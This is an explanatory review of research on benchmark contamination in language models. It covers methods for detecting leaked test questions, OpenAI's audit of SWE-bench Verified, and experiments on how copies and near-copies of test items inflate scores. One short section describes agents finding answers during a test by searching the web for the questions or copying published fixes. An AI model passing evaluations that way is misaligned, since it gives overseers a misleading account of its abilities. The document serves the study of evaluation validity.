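They traced the effect to clipping, a common safeguard that stops reinforcement learning from changing the probability of an answer too much in one step. When they removed it, the simpler method lost 2 points instead of 14. Their explanation is that correct solutions to unseen questions vary more, so clipping discards more of the unusual ones. The model then becomes confident about the typical solutions, and its confidence on unseen questions rises to match its confidence on seen ones.

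The averages are more reliable than the results for single benchmarks. Two of the six benchmarks were yearly editions of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, with 30 questions each, so detectors had only 15 seen and 15 unseen questions to rank in each. LiRA's result for the 2024 edition actually rose, from 82 to 88 per cent.

Detection methods did even worse when models saw the benchmark questions at the end of training. Wang and colleagues took four models that could already reason and fine-tuned them on benchmark questions with worked solutions. Almost every method then performed close to chance. The models had also become more confident on the half of each benchmark they had not seen, so there was little difference to detect.

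Tao and colleagues tested whether detection methods could identify questions that a model had met only during reinforcement learning. When comparing one such question with one the model had not seen, Min-K% Prob and similar methods ranked the pair correctly 42 to 53 per cent of the time on average, across two models. The researchers' own method, Self-Critique, has the model answer a question, then shows it that answer and tells it to solve the problem another way. For both answers, the method records how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens at each step. If the two records are very similar, the model has probably settled on one rewarded solution, and the method flags the question. Self-Critique averaged 70 per cent on one model and 64 on the other. This is an improvement, but even at 70 per cent it ranks three pairs in ten wrongly, which is far too many to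 establish that a model had seen a particular question.

A leak of this kind may also do less harm. In the short runs by Wang and colleagues, questions that appeared only in reinforcement learning raised scores no more than other questions did. Commercial training runs are much longer, so this result is only weakly reassuring.

### Completing a truncated question

Some methods need only the model's replies. The simplest is to show the model the beginning of a test question and see whether it produces the rest.

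This method helped explain a puzzle about Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. In 2025 researchers found that Qwen2.5's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose even when reinforcement learning rewarded answers at random. Llama 3.1, a comparable model from Meta, gained little or nothing from the same training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5 had already seen the problems.

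One can test this by giving a model the first part of a question and counting how often it writes the rest exactly. Given the words "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the original problem with "2<sup>24</sup> a perfect *n*th power?" and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 made up a different problem. Given the first 60 per cent of each question in MATH-500, the mathematical version of Qwen2.5 completed 54.6 per cent of them exactly, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1. The mathematical version of Qwen2.5 also correctly answered 53.6 per cent of these incomplete questions.

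A model that is good at mathematics might be better at guessing how problems continue. To check this, Wu and colleagues used a version of LiveMathBench from May 2025, after the release of Qwen2.5. Given the first 60 per cent of each question, neither model reproduced the rest of any of them, and Qwen2.5 answered only 2 per cent of the incomplete questions correctly. The contrast with its results on MATH-500 is hard to explain unless it had been exposed to that benchmark.

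The results depend heavily on how much text the investigator withholds. When shown 80 per cent of each question, both models restored the rest for 5 per cent of LiveMathBench questions, and Llama 3.1 did so for 17.8 per cent of MATH-500 questions, probably in part because short endings are easy to predict.

Wu and colleagues also concluded that contamination explained the gains from random rewards. When they trained Qwen2.5 on newly generated arithmetic expressions, correct rewards produced steady improvement, but random rewards gave no reliable gain. This supports their explanation but doesn't settle it, because the new expressions differed from MATH-500 problems in other ways. They were bare calculations with no story or proof to follow, and they required a graded reward instead of the usual right-or-wrong one.

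### Guessing a masked wrong option

An investigator can hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. Knowing the subject helps in working out the right answer, but much less in guessing the exact wording of a wrong one. A model that supplies the exact wording may have seen the question.

Reddy and Karmakar tried this on their 513 MMLU questions with six models released in 2024 and 2025. They showed each model the question, the correct answer and the other options, and asked for the missing option. They counted exact matches and partial matches, which shared at least half their words with the original. In a separate test, they blanked out the longest significant word in the question.

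| Model | Wrong option, exact | Wrong option, partial | Missing word, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.6% | 37.6% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.0% | 37.6% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 76.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19.9% | 43.5% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.1% | 37.0% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.4% | 42.7% | 57.8% |

On average, the models partially matched the option or exactly matched the word on 72.5 per cent of the questions. Reddy and Karmakar estimated that random guessing would produce a partial match about 5 per cent of the time and an exact match almost never, so they took this result as strong evidence that the models had memorised the vast majority of the questions.

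But a language model can also use context to guess what is missing. If the visible options are 10, 100 and 1,000, 10,000 is a reasonable guess for the fourth. A missing word is often easier to guess, because the rest of the sentence narrows it down. The 72.5 per cent therefore reflects both memory and ordinary prediction, in unknown proportions.

Reddy and Karmakar suggest that DeepSeek-R1's row is odd because the model stored the ideas in the questions but not their wording. A simpler possibility is that the marking program misread its replies, which tend to be long. A long reply could easily contain half the words of an option without matching it exactly. Misreading might also explain why the model scored only 29.2 per cent on ordinary MMLU questions in the same study, where GPT-4o-mini scored 52.9 and guessing would give 25.

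Islam and colleagues provide direct evidence that models can guess options they have never seen. Their system, FLAME, writes new multiple-choice questions from textbooks. They masked only short or numerical options in these questions and in three older benchmarks, then tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could guess them. All three models succeeded much less often on the new questions, but still guessed some options correctly. Islam and colleagues conjecture that the models inferred these from patterns in the answers.

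Even this comparison is imperfect, because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the new questions and Claude Opus 4.6 checked them, so some of those two models' correct guesses may reflect a familiar style. The older benchmarks might also contain more options that follow a pattern, which would explain part of the difference.

### How often would a model succeed on unseen text?

To interpret any of these results, an investigator needs to know how the model would do on similar text that it had not seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, turn this into a formal test. They choose *N* texts that match the suspect text in source, format and length but that cannot have been in the training data. They run the same procedure on all of them and give each a score, such as the probability that the model produces it. For a suspect text *s*, they calculate

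$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + \text{number of unseen texts that score at least as high as } s}{N + 1}$$

If a suspect text scores higher than all of 99 unseen texts, it gets a p-value of 1/100. If the suspect text were also unseen, it would score this high at most one time in 100. That limit applies to each text separately, so an investigator who checked 1,000 unseen questions at this level would expect to flag about ten of them wrongly.

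Cooper and colleagues tried the comparison on OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended. Given 50 tokens of a passage, the model wrote the next ten exactly for 7.54 per cent of the passages it had seen and 1.84 per cent of those it had not, so about a quarter of the apparent recall was only prediction. When the model had to write the next 50 tokens, the rates fell to 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, and the one supposedly unseen passage that it completed turned out to have been in the training data.

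The comparison also identifies methods that would work on any text. One method searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence. Cooper and colleagues used it to get Llama 2 13B to produce a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and then a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. Producing the Gretzky line this way therefore doesn't show that the model had memorised it.

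A model's failure to reproduce a text proves even less about whether the model had seen it. Researchers measured the probability that Llama 3.1 70B assigned to each passage of *The Da Vinci Code*, and did the same for a later novel by the same author that the model could not have seen. Passages covering 68.5 per cent of the older book were more probable than any of the author's new prose in the later one, which is evidence that the model had stored them. But most of these passages still had a tiny probability. Only 12.3 per cent of the book was in passages that the model would almost certainly reproduce word for word within 100,000 attempts, so an investigator who could see only the model's replies would have missed the rest of the stored text.

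For a benchmark, the matching text would be new questions written in the same way as the old ones. Researchers have occasionally written such sets, including GSM1k for school mathematics, but writing them takes a lot of work and the match is never perfect.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix bugs in software. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and must change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier version and removed those that seemed unfair. It became a standard measure of progress in coding.

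In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, contamination and faulty tests. The original fixes for the benchmark's coding problems are public, as are the software projects' release notes and much of the discussion around them.

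Suspicion arose when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests require a new setting called `edit_only`. The task description doesn't explicitly ask for it, so a programmer could fix the problem properly with a setting of another name and still fail. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a setting might have been added around Django 4.1, which is correct and mentioned in Django's release notes. The exposure helped by supplying the name that the tests required, so the model didn't need to have memorised the repair itself.

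OpenAI then looked for contamination across the whole benchmark. It gave another model, GPT-5, each task's identifier, description, original repair and tests, and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had 15 turns to vary its instructions and questions, and could write the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the other model had revealed. A second judge checked the strongest cases to make sure that GPT-5 hadn't supplied too much of the information itself, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

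All three models reproduced details of some tasks, though the published examples vary in strength.

- Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier of a Django task about usernames. It produced details of the description and the repair, including the exact new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. Nothing in the prompt could have supplied these.
- GPT-5.2 received part of a description, which said that Django shouldn't query its database when the username is missing. It named the right file and function and wrote the exact new condition, which also covers a missing password. A good programmer who knew Django might have guessed much of this from the hint.
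- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted four lines of code and the comment above them from the astronomy package Astropy. The repair had deleted those lines, so they were part of the public code before it. The quotation shows that the model had seen Astropy's code, but not necessarily the repair.

OpenAI didn't report what share of the tasks showed strong contamination, or whether it ran the same interrogation on tasks the models couldn't have seen. The Brunson example shows why this comparison would be useful when the questioner already has the answer and can keep adjusting its prompts. Even so, the Gemini example is hard to explain as a guess.

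The finding about faulty tests doesn't depend on any of this. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 tasks (59.4 per cent). In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests required details that a correct repair needn't have. The tests for one task from the code checker Pylint fail any solution that lacks a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for extra features. A task from the mathematics package SymPy describes one fault, but its tests cover three. Another 5.1 per cent had other problems.

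The 138 tasks were unusually hard, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But 82 tasks are 16.4 per cent of all 500. If a model could not pass any of them without inside knowledge, its highest possible score without that knowledge would be 83.6 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent. Near that limit, a model can gain several points just from having seen details like `edit_only`.

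SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as the replacement, had similar faults. OpenAI had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in it, and no model reproduced a complete repair. But a later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. The best models were by then passing 80.3 per cent of the 731 public tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete repair could pass, so a surprising success is not necessarily a sign of contamination.

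### Answers found during the test

All these methods look for something the model learned in training. An agent, a model that can use tools such as a web browser, may instead find the answer during the test. It might search for the text of a question and open a page with the solution, or look up a software project and copy the published fix. Searching the training data wouldn't reveal this, because the answer was never there. Writing the questions after training doesn't help either if someone publishes the answers before the test.

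In this case, an investigator can look for evidence in the record of the agent's searches, the pages it opened and the files it downloaded. Running the test offline or blocking the sites that hold the answers is safer, but some tasks need the web, and a blocklist is likely to miss copies elsewhere. Even offline, a coding agent could find the fix if its copy of the project included later versions.

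Whether this counts as cheating depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who wants a fault repaired may be glad that the agent found an existing solution, but the resulting score is weak evidence of how well the agent would repair a fault that nobody has fixed yet.

### From exposure to a correct answer

A perfect match between a test question and the training data shows that the model was exposed to the question, but not that it relied on memory to answer it. A model that has seen 147 + 255 = 402 and can also carry digits will answer 402 whether it recalls the sum or works it out.

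Some of the evidence comes closer to showing that a model needed prior exposure to succeed. When Qwen2.5 correctly answered questions with the last 40 per cent missing, it usually can't have worked out the answers from the remaining text alone, so something it had stored must have contributed. But it may have recalled only the rest of the question and then solved the problem. It might also have answered many of these questions correctly without prior exposure if it had been given the full text. In the `edit_only` case, the tests required a name that the description didn't supply, so GPT-5.2 probably needed prior exposure to pass. We can't infer from that case how many of the other tasks it would have failed without exposure.

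To find out how much exposure to a benchmark's questions contributes to a model's score, researchers have to train models with and without those questions and their close copies, then compare the scores. This measures counterfactual memorisation for the whole benchmark.

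## How much do copies and near-copies of test questions raise scores?

Researchers have measured the effect of leaked questions by adding copies of a benchmark to models' training data. Enough exact copies can raise a score from near zero to near the maximum, though the effect fades if the model then trains on a lot of other text. Near-copies are harder to correct for, because in some experiments they also raised scores on questions that had no copy in the training data.

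### Copies of a mathematics test

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models (34 million to 344 million parameters) from scratch on web text mixed with copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. They trained a separate model for each number of copies tested, from zero to 3,162.

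Ten or fewer copies of the test questions barely changed how many problems the models solved. Around 100 copies raised their scores to near the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2 per cent of the training text, much more than an accidental leak is likely to add.

The gains depended on the exact text. When the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or kept the wording but changed the numbers, no model solved more than 0.04 per cent of the altered problems. But models this small can't do competition mathematics at all, so they had no existing skill that the solutions could improve. A larger model might have learned some mathematics from the same copies.

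A single copy did have a clear effect on a more sensitive measure, the cross-entropy loss. This is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each successive token of the reference solution, so a lower loss means that the model finds the solution less surprising. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve relating the loss to the amount of computation used in training, *C*, and the number of copies, *R*:

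$$L(C,R) = E(R) + C_0(R)\,C^{-\alpha(R)}$$

As *C* grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, so *E*(*R*) is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. They estimated it at 3.594 with no copies and 0.0347 with 316, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 3 and 97 per cent for each correct token. Almost every model that had seen at least one copy had a loss below 3.594, so by this measure one copy lowered the loss more than unlimited computation on clean text would.

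That conclusion depends on extrapolating to infinity from a curve fitted to five small models, and a different collection of clean text would give a different limit. It is also little evidence about test scores, since the models that had seen one copy still solved almost no questions.

### Reciting a long solution

The gap between loss and score arises because a model that recites a solution has to get every token right. If it gives each correct token a probability of 99 per cent, it has a 37 per cent chance of reproducing a 100-token solution, but only a 2 per cent chance of reproducing a 400-token one.

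These figures apply when the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, which corresponds to a temperature of one. Users can lower this setting to make the model pick probable tokens more often, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. Raising the temperature from zero to one roughly halved the scores of models trained on ten copies or fewer, but divided the scores of some heavily contaminated models by 40. In the largest model, with 316 copies, accuracy fell by about 45 per cent on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100 per cent on solutions of 400 tokens. At low temperatures, solution length made almost no difference to the accuracy of heavily contaminated models.

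Schaeffer and colleagues explain this by looking at how the loss changes along a solution. At the *t*-th token, it is roughly *E* + *At*<sup>−α</sup>, so the model usually becomes more certain as it goes on. Adding up the losses gives the probability of completing a solution of *T* tokens:

$$P(T) \approx \exp\left(-E(T-1) - \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\left(T^{1-\alpha}-1\right)\right)$$

If *E* is above zero, every token has at least a fixed risk of being wrong, and the chance of success falls exponentially with length. If *E* is close to zero, the result depends on α. When α is one or less, the risk shrinks too slowly and the model eventually makes a mistake. When α is greater than one, the risks add up to a finite total, so the model's chance of reciting a solution stays above a fixed level, however long the solution is.

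### Multiple-choice tests need fewer copies

A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly without reciting any text, because it only has to give the right option more probability than the few wrong ones. A small change from training may therefore be enough. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) mixed questions from seven benchmarks into the training data of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters, repeating some questions more often than others and leaving out 10,000. The largest model correctly answered 52 per cent of the questions it had never seen, 68 per cent of those it had seen four times, 82 per cent of those seen 12 times and 95 per cent of those seen 144 times.

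The smallest model, with 124 million parameters, gained only six points from four copies. Larger models would therefore gain more from a leak of the same size, all else being equal.

But larger models usually also train on more text, which has the opposite effect. Bordt and colleagues gave these models about 20 tokens of text per parameter. This ratio, called Chinchilla after a 2022 model, is meant to make the best use of a fixed computing budget. Developers now use far more text, and Llama 3 70B trained on more than ten times the Chinchilla amount. When Bordt and colleagues trained their smallest model on twice the Chinchilla amount, 12 copies scattered through the text raised its accuracy by 18 points. At 15 times the Chinchilla amount, the same 12 copies had no measurable effect.

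### Forgetting and timing

The models were forgetting the copies. To show this, Bordt and colleagues put all the copies into one early stretch of training and then trained on clean text for a further five times the Chinchilla amount. By the end, even 144 copies had no measurable effect on scores. They also added four copies of several benchmarks partway through the training of a larger model, OLMo-7B, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After they ran 13 per cent of the remaining training, 87 per cent of the gain had disappeared, leaving about two points.

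One cause of forgetting is weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at each training step. The changes made by an early example therefore fade, while newer examples add their own. In the experiments, forgetting was faster than weight decay alone would produce. Bordt and colleagues used weight decay to estimate forgetting in training runs they couldn't afford to repeat, and concluded that Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the data from the start of its training.

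Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, tested the same ideas with models of one and eight billion parameters. They inserted book passages, biographies and benchmark questions into the training text, each a randomly chosen number of times from zero to 256. A given number of copies usually had less effect when the training text was 500 billion tokens long than when it was 100 billion. They also trained smaller models with all the copies placed in one quarter of the training. The finished models had not memorised items copied only in the first quarter, and had memorised items copied only in the last quarter more strongly than items copied throughout.

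Bordt and colleagues found instead that models remembered questions best when the copies were spread throughout training, even better than when they came near the end. In both experiments, the effect of early copies faded. This fading gives limited protection to a well-known benchmark, because its questions appear on many web pages and may recur in the training data until training ends.

A model's score can also fall because it forgets memorised answers, even as its mathematics improves. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training problems, which ought to help with the test. This lowered the test loss of models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test, but raised it for those that had seen more. On altered problems that none of the models had seen, the loss fell in 14 of 17 cases. The contaminated models apparently learned some mathematics but forgot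 solutions they had memorised, and the forgetting had the larger effect on their test results.

### Do copies help with other questions?

Wei and colleagues also checked whether copies of some questions helped with the rest of the same benchmark. The copies mostly didn't, even though a single copy was sometimes enough to raise accuracy on the copied question. Accuracy on unseen questions rose slightly on PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and in some versions of HellaSwag, which asks how a passage continues. It fell on WinoGrande, where the model has to work out which person or thing a sentence refers to.

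Models also did surprisingly badly on memorised questions presented in another form. Wei and colleagues inserted some WinoGrande questions into the training data in multiple-choice form, then tested models on them as fill-in-the-blank sentences. Accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. A model trained on paraphrases of MMLU questions failed to answer the originals. However, models trained on paraphrased biographies could still supply people's personal details when asked in new ways.

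Spiesberger and colleagues found that near-copies did not behave like this when they were included, with worked solutions, in the later rounds of training. In that case, removing the leaked questions from the test is not enough to make the score on the others trustworthy.

### Near-copies in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues first asked how common near-copies are. Olmo 3's developers published its training data, so the researchers could search it for text similar in meaning to test questions. They searched 1 per cent of the pretraining data (the general text that a model learns from first) and all of the fine-tuning data, about 260 gigabytes in total. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether the closest matches were duplicates. The researchers checked 190 of its judgments by hand and had a stronger model recheck the duplicates Gemini reported.

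The search found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises for beginners, and for 76 per cent of the problems in a test from CodeForces, a programming competition website. Olmo 3's developers had filtered their data for copies, but by looking for matching wording. The true figure for CodeForces may be higher, since the search covered only a small part of the pretraining data. The researchers found duplicates for 28 per cent of the CodeForces problems when they checked only the closest passage to each, and for 76 per cent when they checked the closest hundred.

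These percentages depend heavily on a generous definition of a duplicate. One MBPP exercise is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its match in the training data is to find the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. The pair counts as a duplicate because a solution to the list problem also solves the exercise, but only if someone notices that each 0 can be counted as +1 and each 1 as −1.

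Spiesberger and colleagues sorted their matches by type. For CodeForces, 63 per cent were problems with a different statement that the same algorithm would solve, and only 10 per cent were ordinary paraphrases in the same language. For MBPP, the shares were 43 and 19 per cent. In most of the matches behind the 76 per cent figure for CodeForces, Olmo 3 had therefore seen the method applied to a different problem rather than the same problem reworded.

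The other two benchmarks in the study were MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries in which the reader chooses between two suspects, and ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles about matching people to houses, pets and so on. The search found no duplicates of MuSR, but it found that the data Olmo 3's developers used for reinforcement learning contained exact copies of at least 49.5 per cent of the ZebraLogic puzzles. Olmo 3's score on ZebraLogic rose from 28.4 to 32.9 per cent during that round of training, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably account for the rise.

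### Training on half a benchmark

To measure the effect of near-copies, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in two, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or near-copies of one half, and tested it on both halves. The trained half is called "seen" below, although the model may have seen only rewordings of it. They also tested the model on a related benchmark to find out whether it had learned anything more general. They paired MuSR with True Detective, another set of mysteries; ZebraLogic with ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions; and MBPP with HumanEval, another set of Python exercises.

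A strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote out the reasoning for the MuSR and ZebraLogic training examples. The researchers made near-copies of MuSR from the plans behind the original mysteries. Each plan sets out the clues and how they lead to the murderer, so a program can write a new story around the same logic. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, reordered the clues or swapped categories, such as colours for shapes. For MBPP, they reworded the exercises and wrote different Python solutions.

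| Benchmark and training | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, before training | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR, new story with the same logic | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic, before training | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
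| MBPP, before training | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP, near-copies | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

Accuracy on MuSR rose by about 20 points both on the half of the mysteries that had copies in the model's training data and on the half that did not. The model's score on True Detective stayed about the same. The researchers call this pattern shallow generalisation.

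Olmo 3 may have learned how to solve this type of mystery from Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote the reasoning in its training data. Claude scores 91.6 per cent on MuSR, and Olmo 3 ended up within about six points of that. When a weaker model that scores 84 per cent wrote the reasoning instead, Olmo 3 reached only 81 to 83 per cent. Training on non-duplicate passages about similar topics hardly changed Olmo 3's score, so exposure to the topic wasn't enough.

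On ZebraLogic, paraphrases made almost no difference, and combining all three kinds of change lowered accuracy to about 28 per cent on both halves. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that the altered puzzles and their solutions differed too much from the originals. The model had already trained on exact copies of about half the puzzles, including many of the "unseen" ones, so paraphrases may have added little.

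Exact copies of MBPP exercises mostly raised scores on the copied exercises, as simple memorisation would. Near-copies raised scores on both halves, but the seven-point gain on the unseen half could be chance because there were so few questions. The rise of nearly 12 points on HumanEval is harder to attribute to chance, and it doesn't fit the description of shallow generalisation. In an earlier version of their paper, Spiesberger and colleagues suggested that the near-copies were varied enough to make the model learn something more general.

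The evidence that the other gains were shallow is weaker than it may look in the table. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on True Detective, so those mysteries may have been too hard to show a modest improvement in its reasoning. The science questions in ARC-Challenge have little in common with logic puzzles, and a model could become much better at puzzles without learning any science.

### A more realistic dose

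In ordinary fine-tuning, near-copies would be mixed with a lot of unrelated material. To imitate this, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how common near-copies of MBPP questions are. They found that 40 per cent of the 0.1 per cent of passages closest to each test question were duplicates, or about four in every 10,000 training examples.

They then fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples of ordinary instructions and answers. In the contaminated version, they replaced 500 of these examples (5 per cent) with near-copies of 125 MuSR mysteries, four for each. In a third version, they used 500 exact copies instead. The results on the other 125 mysteries after ten passes through the data were as follows.

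| Model | Clean data | Near-copies | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Training on near-copies of some mysteries raised accuracy on the others by 10 to 11 points in all three models. The evidence is stronger for the two Qwen models, because their gains had already appeared after five passes. Olmo 3 showed no gain at that stage, and part of its later advantage arose because the clean version's accuracy fell from 57.4 to 51.0 per cent between the fifth and tenth passes.

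The dose is also probably too high to call "realistic". MBPP's exercises are so basic that programmers constantly write similar ones independently, whereas the search found nothing like MuSR in Olmo 3's data. At the estimated rate, a fine-tuning set of two million examples, about the size of Olmo 3's, would contain 800 near-copies of each question. Few benchmarks are likely to have that many unless a developer deliberately generates practice material. Developers now generate large amounts of reworded and synthetic text, so the rate in commercial training data could be higher or lower than in Olmo 3's.

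The experiments also don't show what happens in larger models or when near-copies appear in pretraining. The models had seven to nine billion parameters and were trained on the MuSR near-copies after their developers had finished the main training, with no later training that could have made them forget the near-copies. Wei and colleagues inserted paraphrases of MMLU questions during pretraining and found no improvement, even on the original questions. They suspect that a handful of examples in pretraining isn't enough to teach a task.

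The type of benchmark may also matter. A single program generated all the MuSR mysteries, so a method that solves some of them is likely to solve others. MMLU's questions come from many separate subjects, and training on a reworded chemistry question does little to help a model answer law questions. Training on near-copies of some questions probably helps most with the rest when all the questions in a benchmark are built the same way, though neither experiment tested this directly.

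### Why removing copied questions isn't enough

Developers usually deal with contamination by removing copied questions from the training data or the test, but the MuSR results show why this may not work. A developer could confirm that none of the 125 unseen mysteries had a copy in the training data and report the score on those alone, but that score would still be about 20 points higher than if the model had not been trained on the other half.

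A model trained on near-copies of some MuSR mysteries scored 85.8 per cent on those mysteries and 86.2 per cent on the others, so having a near-copy of a particular mystery seems to have made no difference. But a model trained without near-copies of any MuSR mystery scored only 66 per cent. Even the definition of counterfactual memorisation would miss this effect if applied to one question at a time. The comparison model's training data therefore has to exclude near-copies of every question in the benchmark, including questions that won't be in the final test.

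The higher score shows that the model can solve about 86 per cent of unseen MuSR mysteries. It would probably solve about the same share of new ones generated by the same program, which is what a held-out test is supposed to measure. But the score isn't evidence about reasoning in general, and comparing it with the score of a model that hasn't had the same practice doesn't show which one reasons better.

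Spiesberger and colleagues say that benchmark scores mix real improvement with the effects of near-copies. They don't claim that progress on benchmarks is an illusion. Their experiments show that near-copies can matter, but not how much of any commercial model's score comes from near-copies and how much from real improvement.

### When is practice legitimate?

Working through past papers before sitting a new exam is not generally considered cheating. A language model that trains on murder mysteries and gets better at unseen ones has done something similar, so it may seem unfair to call its training data contaminated.

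In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt describe a related problem that they think distorts evaluation. Training on the test task means training a model on the kind of task that a benchmark sets, which a developer can do without using any of the benchmark's questions. If one developer has trained its model on thousands of logic puzzles and another hasn't, the difference between the models' scores on a puzzle benchmark will partly reflect that training. Giving both models the same practice on such puzzles before the test would make the comparison fairer.

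Fine-tuning can raise a model's score even when the training data is clean, meaning that it contains no near-copies of the test questions. After Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the two Qwen models on clean data, the models' accuracy on the unseen MuSR mysteries rose by about eight points. These models had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so they may have improved simply by learning to answer in the expected way.

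Whether such a gain is legitimate depends on what people use the score for. Someone who wants a model to write short Python functions should be pleased that it was trained to write them, and a developer who is trying to cover all common tasks in training would count the gain as a success. But the score is misleading if it is meant to show that the model can solve programming problems unlike any in its training data.

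The broad definition of a semantic duplicate makes it harder to tell memorisation from generalisation. In 23 per cent of the MBPP matches, the training example was a more general version of the test problem. A model that learns to sort a list of any length and then sorts a list of five has applied a general method to a particular case, as a model that generalises should. Counting such examples as contamination risks treating most successful training as exposure to the test questions.

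Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting the main benchmark alongside a related one on which the model already scores well above chance. If practice raises only the main score, the model probably learned something narrow. But this method requires a judgement about how closely related the two benchmarks should be. HumanEval and MBPP both ask for short Python functions, so a model could improve on both by getting used to that format. If the main benchmark is logic puzzles and the related one is ARC-Challenge, the two are so different that even a real improvement in reasoning might not raise the second score.

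## Do scores hold on new and altered questions?

A more direct way to check a benchmark score is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score falls. If the new questions match the old ones well, a fall suggests that the model had seen the old questions or that its developers had tuned it to do well on them. Researchers can also alter the old questions. This takes less work and can reveal more about how a model reaches its answers, but an altered question may be harder than the original.

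### A second version of GSM8k

GSM8k, which OpenAI released in 2021, has about 8,500 word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. OpenAI set aside 1,319 of them as a test. By June 2024 the best models scored over 95 per cent on it, and many researchers suspected that leaked test questions had helped. To find out, Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, commissioned a second test, GSM1k. They reported the results in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024).

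Each writer saw three GSM8k problems that took the same number of steps and wrote a new one of that length, without help from a language model. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the writer's answer, and the team discarded it if the answers differed. This left 1,419 of the original 2,108 problems, and an audit reduced them to 1,375. Because models do worse with large numbers, the team also dropped problems until the answers were about as large as GSM8k's, which left 1,205 questions in the final test. Scale AI paid its workers about $180,000 for the project, or roughly $150 for each question it kept.

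Comparing scores on GSM8k and GSM1k is fair only if the two tests are equally hard. When 19 people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five, they succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 20 per cent, so this is good evidence that the styles match. The evidence on difficulty is weaker. Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.1 from GSM8k and 4.4 from GSM1k, but a group that small can't reveal a slight difference. Two models trained on text from before GSM8k existed also showed little difference between the tests, but one of the models, GPT-2, solved less than 1 per cent of the problems on either test.

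The team then gave both tests to 63 models, using two prompts. The standard prompt includes five worked examples from GSM8k's training problems. The alternative uses examples from elsewhere and asks for the answer in a slightly different form. A minus sign in the table means the model did worse on the new questions.

| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Change, standard prompt | Change, alternative prompt |
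|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 | −5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 | −7.4 |
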